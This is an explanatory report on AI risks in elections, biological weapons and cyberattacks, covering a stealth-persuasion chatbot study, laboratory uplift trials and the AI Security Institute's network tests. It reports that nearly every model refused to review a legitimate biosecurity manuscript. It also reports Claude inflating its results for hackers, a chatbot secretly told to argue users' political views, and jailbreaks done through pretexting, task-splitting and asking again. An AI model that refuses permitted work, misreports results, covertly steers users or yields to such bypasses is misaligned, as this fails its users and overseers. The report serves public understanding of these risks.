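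The researchers built a chatbot service that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, and at most once per conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

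The researchers measured the results in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. They also worked out how people would have voted if a payment of $1,500 a month had been on the ballot.

| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in views of basic income | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
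| Shift on the yes-or-no item | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The stealth effect was only just distinguishable from zero on the main scale, and was not on the yes-or-no item, where the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

One reason for the small effect is that many people never met the argument. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it come up. If the other 60% account for the whole effect, the shift per exposed person is:

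**0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD**

Velez and colleagues' own estimate is 0.068 SD. They counted only conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, and assignment to the stealth group raised the share of people who had such a conversation by 51 percentage points. Both estimates are far below the 0.36 SD effect of an open conversation. If a stealth mention had worked as well as an open conversation, the average shift across the group would have been 0.60 × 0.36, or about 0.22 SD, more than six times the shift the researchers found.

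The mentions were therefore weak, probably because they were short. Each stealth conversation had a median of 54 words about basic income, against 212 in the open one. Repetition did not make up for the shortness. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views did not change any more.

Timing may also exaggerate the gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas some people in the stealth group had last seen the argument weeks earlier. If the open conversation's effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the British study, it would shrink from 0.36 SD to around 0.14 SD after a month, about twice the stealth effect per exposed person. Nobody knows whether it did, because Velez and colleagues cancelled their follow-up survey after finding such a small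 stealth effect.

Several features of the experiment made persuasion easier than it would be in ordinary life. The researchers paid participants $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. They chose basic income because it comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money and because few Americans have firm views on it, whereas many have firm views on presidential candidates. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had encountered the argument, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to every user's home screen. They estimated that reaching the same 60% would have taken another 11 weeks without these additions.

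Other features of the study worked against the chatbot. Participants knew they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a determined company could also train it to persuade, as Hackenburg and colleagues had done with their Llama models. The company could also make the chatbot push harder, although users might notice. Even with the study's restrained instructions, people in the stealth group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. The company could therefore lose customers, and the chatbot could become less persuasive, since DiGiuseppe and Robison found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) that people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is politically biased.

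### Voters who ask for advice

Voters sometimes bring up an election with a chatbot themselves. In July 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat named Taylor who asked Claude how to vote strategically in the Los Angeles mayoral primary to stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a member of the City Council.

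It is hard to say how many voters get political information from chatbots. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* found that 15% of 1,892 registered voters polled in May 2026 planned to do so. Actual use appears much lower. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from late September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or some 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation. Similarly, Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* found that users mostly wanted information rather than recommendations, and asked for more information near elections.

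These figures are compatible because the poll counted people and Anthropic counted conversations. If 15% of users each asked about the election once in a month, and every user had 30 conversations that month, election questions would make up 0.15 ÷ 30, or 0.5%, of all conversations. A tiny share of conversations could therefore come from a sizeable minority of voters, although a single factual question about polling hours would count the same as a long discussion of the candidates.

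Chatbots seem to avoid recommending a candidate outright unless users explain what they want. Before the midterms, Evertune, a company that sells analysis of chatbots' answers about brands, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and four other AI services "who should I vote for", and none named a candidate. Claude, which was not among the six, gave Taylor a name after she explained her politics and her aim.

Chatbots' answers are less neutral than these refusals suggest. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost every day from July to November 2024. Every model's answers changed to some degree when the question included a phrase such as "I am a Democrat". The models most often linked Trump with words such as "divisive" and "corrupt", and Harris with "compassionate". These models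 are now old. According to a review of later research in *VoteGEO-Bench* (Zhang and Xiao, 2026), models lean left on American politics but show no consistent lean in South Korea.

A chatbot's accuracy depends partly on whether it searches the web, because its training data stop at a certain date and may leave out recent candidates. Anthropic tested whether Claude would search when it needed to, using more than 600 versions of questions about the midterms. Chatbots often got election questions wrong in surveys from around 2024, but those the Brennan Center tested in 2026 made only small mistakes about election deniers' claims.

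Campaigns can also influence the answers of chatbots that search the web. Zhang and Xiao examined the sources that four AI models cited when asked which party to vote for in Japan's 2026 election. Between 25% and 44% of the citations were to self-published material, such as the parties' own websites, and no more than 3% were to independent institutions such as government agencies. In simulations, rewriting a web page to promote a particular party usually made the model mention that party more. Zhang and Xiao did not measure whether the mentions were favourable or would change anyone's vote.

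The stealth experiment's results are less reassuring for voters who ask chatbots for advice, because those results depended largely on how rarely politics came up. As a rough estimate, if 15% of voters consulted a slanted chatbot and it raised one candidate's share among them by 2 points, as the pro-Harris chatbot did, that candidate would gain 0.3 points overall. With the 7-point effect found in Canada, the gain would be about 1 point. Both figures are probably too high, because they assume that all these voters use the same slanted chatbot, have conversations as forceful as those in the experiments, and stay persuaded until polling day. People who raise politics with a chatbot also tend to be the most politically engaged, and their views are usually the hardest to change.

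The risk is probably greater in contests that voters know little about. When Lin and colleagues ran their experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits on the 100-point scale. A voter who asks a chatbot to explain a long ballot may have no opinion on half the questions.

Outsiders can check for secret changes to a chatbot's instructions by regularly asking it the same questions and comparing its answers, as Cen and colleagues did in 2024. They found several abrupt shifts during the campaign, some of which did not match any update the companies had announced.

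## Help for makers of biological weapons

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told the Senate in July 2023 that some steps in using biology to cause harm depend on knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic, the company he heads, and biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could supply this knowledge. They found that models at the time could fill in some of the steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

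Amodei made a stronger claim when he spoke than he did in writing. In the spoken sentence quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, he left out the condition about guardrails and said "many more actors" would be able to carry out large-scale attacks. The written version is about how many people would have the technical capability. Outsiders could not check the study behind either version, because Amodei described it only in outline and offered senators the details in private. His forecast of two to three years pointed to a date between July 2025 and July 2026.

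### From a test score to an attack

Critics most often cite results from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities. Luca Righetti, who later helped run the largest laboratory trial, wrote in an essay for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, that such scores had become less useful as models improved. As long as models did worse than experts, developers could cite the scores to rule out the danger. A model that outscores experts might be dangerous, but its score does not show that anyone could do more harm with its help.

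*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) argued that this depends on whether a would-be attacker can turn knowledge into a workable plan, carry it out in a laboratory, and release the result successfully.

Critics and doubters can look at the same evidence and disagree, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of writing a sound plan, a 1% chance of making it work in the laboratory, and a 10% chance of a successful release. The chance of completing all three steps is 0.01%. If AI raises the first figure to 40% and doesn't change the others, the total becomes 0.04%, which is four times as high but still very small. If AI also helps in the laboratory, the total rises much faster, so most of the dispute is about that step.

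### The trials of 2023 and 2024

In a 2023 exercise described by Peppin and colleagues, three small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. The researchers who ran the exercise concluded that chatbots would make the most dangerous pathogens widely accessible. They had no comparison group, so nobody could tell how far the students would have got with a search engine.

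Two trials published in January 2024 compared people who had a chatbot and the internet with people who had only the internet. In one, RAND, an American think tank, had 15 teams of three people write attack plans for four scenarios. Experts scored the plans, and RAND concluded that the existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought this might be an overstatement because the teams had only written plans. The comparison also relied on few teams, with only one per scenario using each of the two chatbots.

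OpenAI recruited 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 students, and compared those who had GPT-4 with those who had only the internet. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher and students with it scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model the same year but did not publish enough detail for anyone to judge the claim.

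Peppin and colleagues used these results to make the fullest version of the doubters' case. The group, which includes Kapoor and Bommasani, judged chatbots by marginal risk, as those two had done with open-weight models. They concluded that the models of 2024 did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond that of internet access. They also pointed out that getting information is only an early step in making a weapon. Specialist training and a well-equipped laboratory are much harder to get, and some estimates put the number of people with the necessary skills and access at about 30,000 worldwide. No study had yet tested whether better information led to success at the later steps. They thought governments had moved ahead of the evidence and should pay more attention to AI built for biology and less to general chatbots.

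They were right about the missing laboratory evidence. Their reading of the trials is less convincing, because a non-significant result from a small trial is weak evidence that there is no effect. They also noted that three of the four studies they tabulated had involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific. Their conclusion was about the models of the time, and they did not rule out that later ones would help more.

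They also doubted the danger from specialised design tools, which predict or generate biological molecules, because the predictions often held up poorly outside simulations. That doubt now looks more dated. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) noted that scientists had recently used AI to produce novel viruses, and called for layered defences before such abilities advance further.

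### 153 novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on the laboratory step comes from a randomised trial that Active Site, a research non-profit, ran in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

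Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and could not reproduce by itself. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and the scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

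| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Core: growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Core: assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Core: producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Warm-up: measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Extension: measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The top row reflects four successes with AI and five without. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The outcome also seems to have depended on a few unusually able participants. If success at each task had been unrelated to the others, an internet user's chance of passing all three would have been 0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12, or about 1.2%, which is roughly one person in the group. Five passed. Part of the reason the number was higher is that participants had to pass the cell task before they could try to produce the virus. Random assignment can easily put one or two more unusually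 able people in one group than in the other.

With so few successes, the trial could rule out only very large effects. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by about 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and outside experts had also expected a clear benefit. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

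After the fact, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. It uses results on each task to inform the estimates for the others and allows for differences in participants' ability. The figure of about 1.4 comes from this model. For a typical task, the estimated success rate with AI is 1.42 times the rate without it, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helps at all. This figure is easily mistaken for the effect on the whole workflow. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35.

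In the internet group, 6.6% of novices completed the core tasks. Multiplying that by the estimate of 1.32 gives about 9 in 100 with AI, and the top of the range gives about 16. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably did not make most novices competent, but they could have doubled the number who succeeded, which would matter for a warning about "many more actors".

Other results suggested a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. The difference in success rates on the cell-growing task just missed statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059). It was significant among those who attended nearly every session, where 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63% of the other group.

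The trial's conditions were in some ways easier than a real attacker's. The researchers provided a working laboratory and supplies, simplified some of the tasks, and never asked anyone to combine them into a complete project. But a determined attacker might also do better than these participants, who had only 156 hours and four hours of training in how to use AI. Two-fifths of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work, though participants who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to rate AI's help lower, while the internet group became more confident that AI would have helped them. Righetti thought that nobody yet knew whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world.

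The trial took place at the start of the period Amodei's forecast covered and, as the forecast assumed, without guardrails. The models did not fill in all the missing pieces, at least for these novices.

### The same models, at a computer

A second study of novices from the same period got a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult questions and programming tasks from eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

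The figure is in fact a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is nearer three and a half times. At 5%, the odds are 1 right answer to 19 wrong ones. Multiplying by 4.16 gives:

**1/19 × 4.16 ≈ 0.22, or about 18% right**

This is still a large gain, well above the 1.42 that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task. Novices with AI also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison. On a test of practical virology, novices with AI averaged 28%, compared with 22% for the experts and 5% for novices without AI.

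Zhang and colleagues had a small sample. Ten people without a scientific background answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, so much of the result depends on how those ten used it. AI made no clear difference on one long virology task for which the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper. This suggests that part of the benefit on other tasks came from finding the right source quickly.

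On most of the problem sets, the best model alone outperformed novices who had access to several models. The novices evidently discarded some correct answers or failed to ask for them. As they learn to use AI better, uplift could increase even if the models stay the same.

Zhang and colleagues also reported that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The figure is based on what participants wrote, so it includes anyone who did not mention the subject. Even so, it is a poor result for safeguards that were supposed to prevent this kind of help.

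### Tacit knowledge or wrong advice

Participants in both studies used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so differences between models cannot explain why AI helped so much more at the computer than in the laboratory. Many skeptics attribute the gap to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. Hong and colleagues took the popularity of YouTube as a sign of this, since a video can show how a healthy cell culture looks or how to keep equipment sterile.

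Anthropic has argued that a sufficiently advanced model could itself be a source of tacit knowledge because, unlike a website, it can answer questions while the work is going on. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) objected instead that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. People can learn to handle a pipette in days with supervision, or in weeks without it, while diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. They accepted that expert judgement is a real barrier but thought a dangerous outcome might not require it, and pointed to the thousands of schoolchildren and students who learn basic laboratory skills every year.

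The trial gives them some support. More than half of the novices managed to grow cells using only the internet, though Hong and colleagues had expected this to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. But the low success rates on the later tasks show that basic skills were not enough to complete the whole workflow in eight weeks.

Assembling DNA, the task where AI appeared to make no difference, begins with a decision people make at a computer. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 AI users who began this task as having asked for the right materials, but many of them had asked for several items, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 of the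 60 used a workable approach in their final attempt, and 12 succeeded.

This changes where the failures seem to have occurred. The 12 successes are 41% of the 29 but only 21% of the 56, and the lower rate makes it look as though most people failed at the bench. If all 60 had received sound advice and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be about 32% of the whole AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group.

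The estimate is probably too high, because the people who picked a workable approach were presumably also better at the practical work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledged that the others might have failed in the lab anyway. Still, tacit knowledge cannot explain a mistake that a participant made before starting lab work.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the models of 2026 no longer make these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. If so, the trial's most reassuring result is already out of date. But no one has yet shown that the newer models' advice can get novices through the laboratory work, and only another trial could test this. Righetti wanted a trial about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while participants were still in the laboratory.

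### Novices and experts

All of the laboratory evidence is about novices, and some critics think this is the wrong group to study. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they should benefit from a better model sooner. A developer that waits for novices to succeed before it tightens its safeguards would then act late. Past cases have also involved trained people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose members included science graduates, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence scientist had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. However, Aum's biological attacks failed despite its members' scientific education and a great deal of money, and the cult killed people with nerve gas instead.

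The argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose that one American in a million would commit mass murder if given the means. That would be about 300 people in the general population, but only 0.2 among the roughly 200,000 people with biology doctorates. Under the formula for added harm, AI would have to raise an expert's chance of success 1,500 times as much as a novice's to add the same number of successful attacks. For example, if it raised each novice's chance by 0.001 percentage points, it would have to raise each expert's by 1.5 points.

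A gap that wide is quite possible, since a novice's chance of success may be practically zero with or without AI. Experts might also do more damage with each success, and governments can hire them in teams. The most worrying group could be the people in between, who have a biology degree and some laboratory experience but are stuck on one or two steps.

AI developers run most of the trials with experts and publish the results in system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. Anthropic reported in late 2025 that biologists with doctorates scored about twice as high on a written virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In 2026 it reported a similar comparison for Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the general public. Plans that experts wrote with the model's help averaged 64% of the available marks, against 37% for plans written with only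 the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but none of the plans was fully workable.

OpenAI's gains of less than one point in ten in 2024 are small compared with these. Different companies set and marked the tasks, so the numbers do not form a trend, but they suggest that "no significant uplift" no longer describes AI's effect on experts' written plans. They do not measure how AI affects experts' laboratory work, the same gap that Peppin and colleagues found in the evidence on novices. Righetti expected laboratory trials with experts to be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define.

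Anthropic has also tested novices on planning. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the company's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 had shown notable uplift, although such trials typically had only eight to ten participants. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025, a month before Active Site's trial began.

### Five cases from Anthropic's users

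Trials that measure what people can do with AI don't show who is trying to use it for weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of possible misuse for biological weapons, three involving viruses and two involving toxins. The company believed it was the first AI developer to publish evidence of this kind. All the users were working scientists, several with links to state or military institutions, and they had reached Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

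The amount of help they got varied a great deal:

- In the first case, someone sought help with a grant application for research into making a virus spread more easily, planned at a military institute. Anthropic's filter blocked all of those requests, though the users later got editorial help with related papers.
- A second researcher, who was studying how a virus adapts to new hosts, could use only Anthropic's weakest models. They provided mostly clerical help over several weeks.
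- In the third case, a much newer model drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. The filter let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.
- The fourth and fifth cases concerned toxins that might also lead to medicines. The work went largely unhindered, because Anthropic had designed the filter to keep novices away from known weapons.

The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* described the cases as "several potential plots", but Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, nor did it treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. The word "blocked" also overstates what Anthropic did, since in the last three cases Claude did much of what the users wanted before Anthropic closed their accounts.

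Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody could determine from these cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. The pathogens already circulate naturally, so there are good public health reasons to study them, and armies also fund research to protect their own troops. The scientists could have hidden their identities to protect a secret programme, or equally because they wanted the same tools as their American colleagues. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, which fits the innocent explanation at least as well.

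The report is better evidence that skilled researchers at state institutions want these models enough to go to some trouble to get them. These researchers are much closer to the experts in the system cards than to Active Site's undergraduates.

Anthropic had been confident that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It said it could no longer give this assurance for its newest models, and it released Claude Fable 5 with tighter restrictions on biology. Amodei had forecast a substantial risk that AI would supply every missing piece within two to three years. Just after that period ended, his company reported a weaker conclusion, that it could not rule out serious help to experts.

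Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic for publishing the cases but was more worried that no US policy requires developers to test for such risks. Anthropic concluded that filters cannot separate good research from bad when both involve the same questions, and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

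Filters already interfere with legitimate work. Turner (2026) asked AI agents to look for errors in the manuscript of *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, a review of biosecurity testing. Nearly every model refused because of the subject, so Turner checked it by hand.

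## AI-assisted cyberattacks

An AI agent that writes and runs software can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, since breaking into a computer network takes no laboratory work. Good advice about growing cells, by contrast, is of little use to a person who cannot do that work.

A cyberattack usually has four steps. The attacker finds a flaw, such as a programming mistake or an employee who will give away a password, and then uses it to break in. Next, they move through the network, collecting more passwords and looking for important machines. Finally, they steal data, shut systems down or do other damage. Defenders can stop the attack at any step.

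### What AI offered hackers in 2023

The UK government's discussion paper of October 2023 warned that frontier AI was likely to "significantly exacerbate existing cyber risks", because potentially anyone could use it to launch faster and larger attacks. Most of the help it described was with the early steps of an attack. Models could gather information about a target, criticise a plan, and write personalised messages to trick employees into handing over passwords, which is how most attackers get in. People had also used them to help write viruses that change over time to avoid detection. Models offered mainly advice on the later steps, but the paper warned that future systems might carry out whole attacks on their own.

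Skeptics replied that skilled attackers gained little from AI assistance. The discussion paper partly supported this view, describing the uplift from current models as limited because they often hallucinated. Kapoor and colleagues also estimated that the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws was low.

But the discussion paper also reported that AI was already saving skilled attackers time, which they could spend on attacking more targets.

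### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

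Human operators chose the targets. Claude then looked for flaws, wrote the code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other machines, and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while the operators approved the main decisions, such as whether to exploit a flaw and which data to take. The operators got round Claude's safety training by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

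The group was professional and well funded, and AI still saved it a great deal of labour, which is hard to reconcile with the view that skilled attackers gain little. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and a human operator took two to ten minutes to review the work. At that ratio, one operator could in principle supervise about 25 intrusions at once.

The real number would have been lower, because Claude often exaggerated its results. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its output. The operators relied mostly on standard hacking tools that anyone can download, which suggests that AI gave them speed and scale rather than new methods. Anthropic did not name the victims or estimate their losses, and outsiders cannot check its figure of 80% to 90%.

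### The model Anthropic held back

Anthropic (2026) announced on 7 April that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company considered the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws. It did not release the model to the general public and set up Project Glasswing, in which companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase would use it to secure important software.

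Their head start was short. On 30 April the software developer Willison (2026) pointed out that British government testers had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. The comparison is evidence that Mythos was not unique, but it does not show that Mythos was harmless. Some doubters concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). GPT-5.5's release also means that one company can delay the spread of such a capability by only a few weeks if its rivals do not do the same. Anthropic released a modestly stronger successor, Mythos 5, in June.

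### Tests on simulated networks

Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body behind the GPT-5.5 comparison, has tested frontier models since November 2023. In early 2024, the best models completed about 10% of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, which require one to three years of experience. About two years later, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the figure at 50%.

The institute also estimates the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that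 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. By then the test was almost too easy to be useful. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all of them every time.

The institute's other method is to have a model attack a simulated company network. One network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. An updated version of Mythos Preview took over the network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. However, the network was weakly defended, and the models started with access to it.

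The institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, which follows standard security practice and has no deliberately planted attack route. The institute expected it to remain difficult for some time. In December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. The times and costs below are from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

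| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier networks.

A real company would be harder to attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) noted that nobody was watching the network for intruders, so the test could not show whether a model would avoid detection. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, so the result is better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. Zero Energy was also smaller than most corporate networks, although a small network has fewer ways in.

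The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which OpenAI keeps on for the public. Attackers can avoid such safeguards by using open-weight models, but they must wait for these to catch up with closed ones. In July the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. One of the open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused requests, but the testers could get past this by asking again.

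The gap has roughly held since. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that a Chinese model, whose developer published the weights in November, matched the model Anthropic released in June on three new networks. If the gap stays at four to seven months, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027.

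### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, and once they have repaired a flaw everywhere, no attacker can use it again, which should favour defence over the long run. However, the British discussion paper described the balance between attack and defence as uncertain. It warned that defence might lag in the short term, because detecting and repairing flaws with AI might require far more capable systems than existed in 2023. In November 2026, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, still thought AI was better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Associated Press, 2026).

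The largest case so far involved PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the world's websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. ABC News reported in *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (2026) that governments and companies worked through the night to install the fixes and took hundreds of websites offline. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI said AI had found the flaws before attackers did.

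The flaws were harder to fix than to find. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reported that a security audit had found one of them in 2024. The small team responsible could not agree on a fix that would not break other software, and nobody then knew how an attacker could use the flaw to run their own code on a server. The work stalled repeatedly until AI companies reviewed PHP in August 2026, and the release came two months after that. AI can find flaws much faster than a small team can repair them, and much important software depends on small teams.

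Once a fix is released, attackers can study it to work out the flaw, so organisations need to install it before they do. Google reported in November that hackers were using AI to study fixes in this way. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 organisations install a fix at an even pace over 30 days. An attacker who needs ten days to work out the flaw will find 667 of them still exposed. If AI cuts the ten days to one, 967 will be exposed. To bring that number back to 667, the organisations would have to finish installing the fix in three days instead of 30.

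In response to the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged IT teams to install fixes within hours and connect fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

AI could also help people write software with fewer flaws to begin with. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of reusable code. A computer can check these proofs, and they cover every input within their stated limits, whereas testing tries only a limited number. Such proofs used to be rare because they took so much expert labour. The work for one operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. A proof protects only the property it covers, so an attacker can still steal a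 password or attack another program.

Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more probably depends on who is defending. A large technology company gets the best models early and has engineers to act on what the models find. A small hospital running old software has neither advantage and will face faster attackers.

### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft's email and office services failed worldwide on 11 November 2026. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November. The next day, Apple, the hotel chain Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had failures.

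Conspiracy theories spread on social media, but the government and the companies maintained there was no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix and ruled out AI agents. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that installing the PHP fixes had caused some systems to "not come back up", including at the NSA. If he was right, AI contributed indirectly to one outage.

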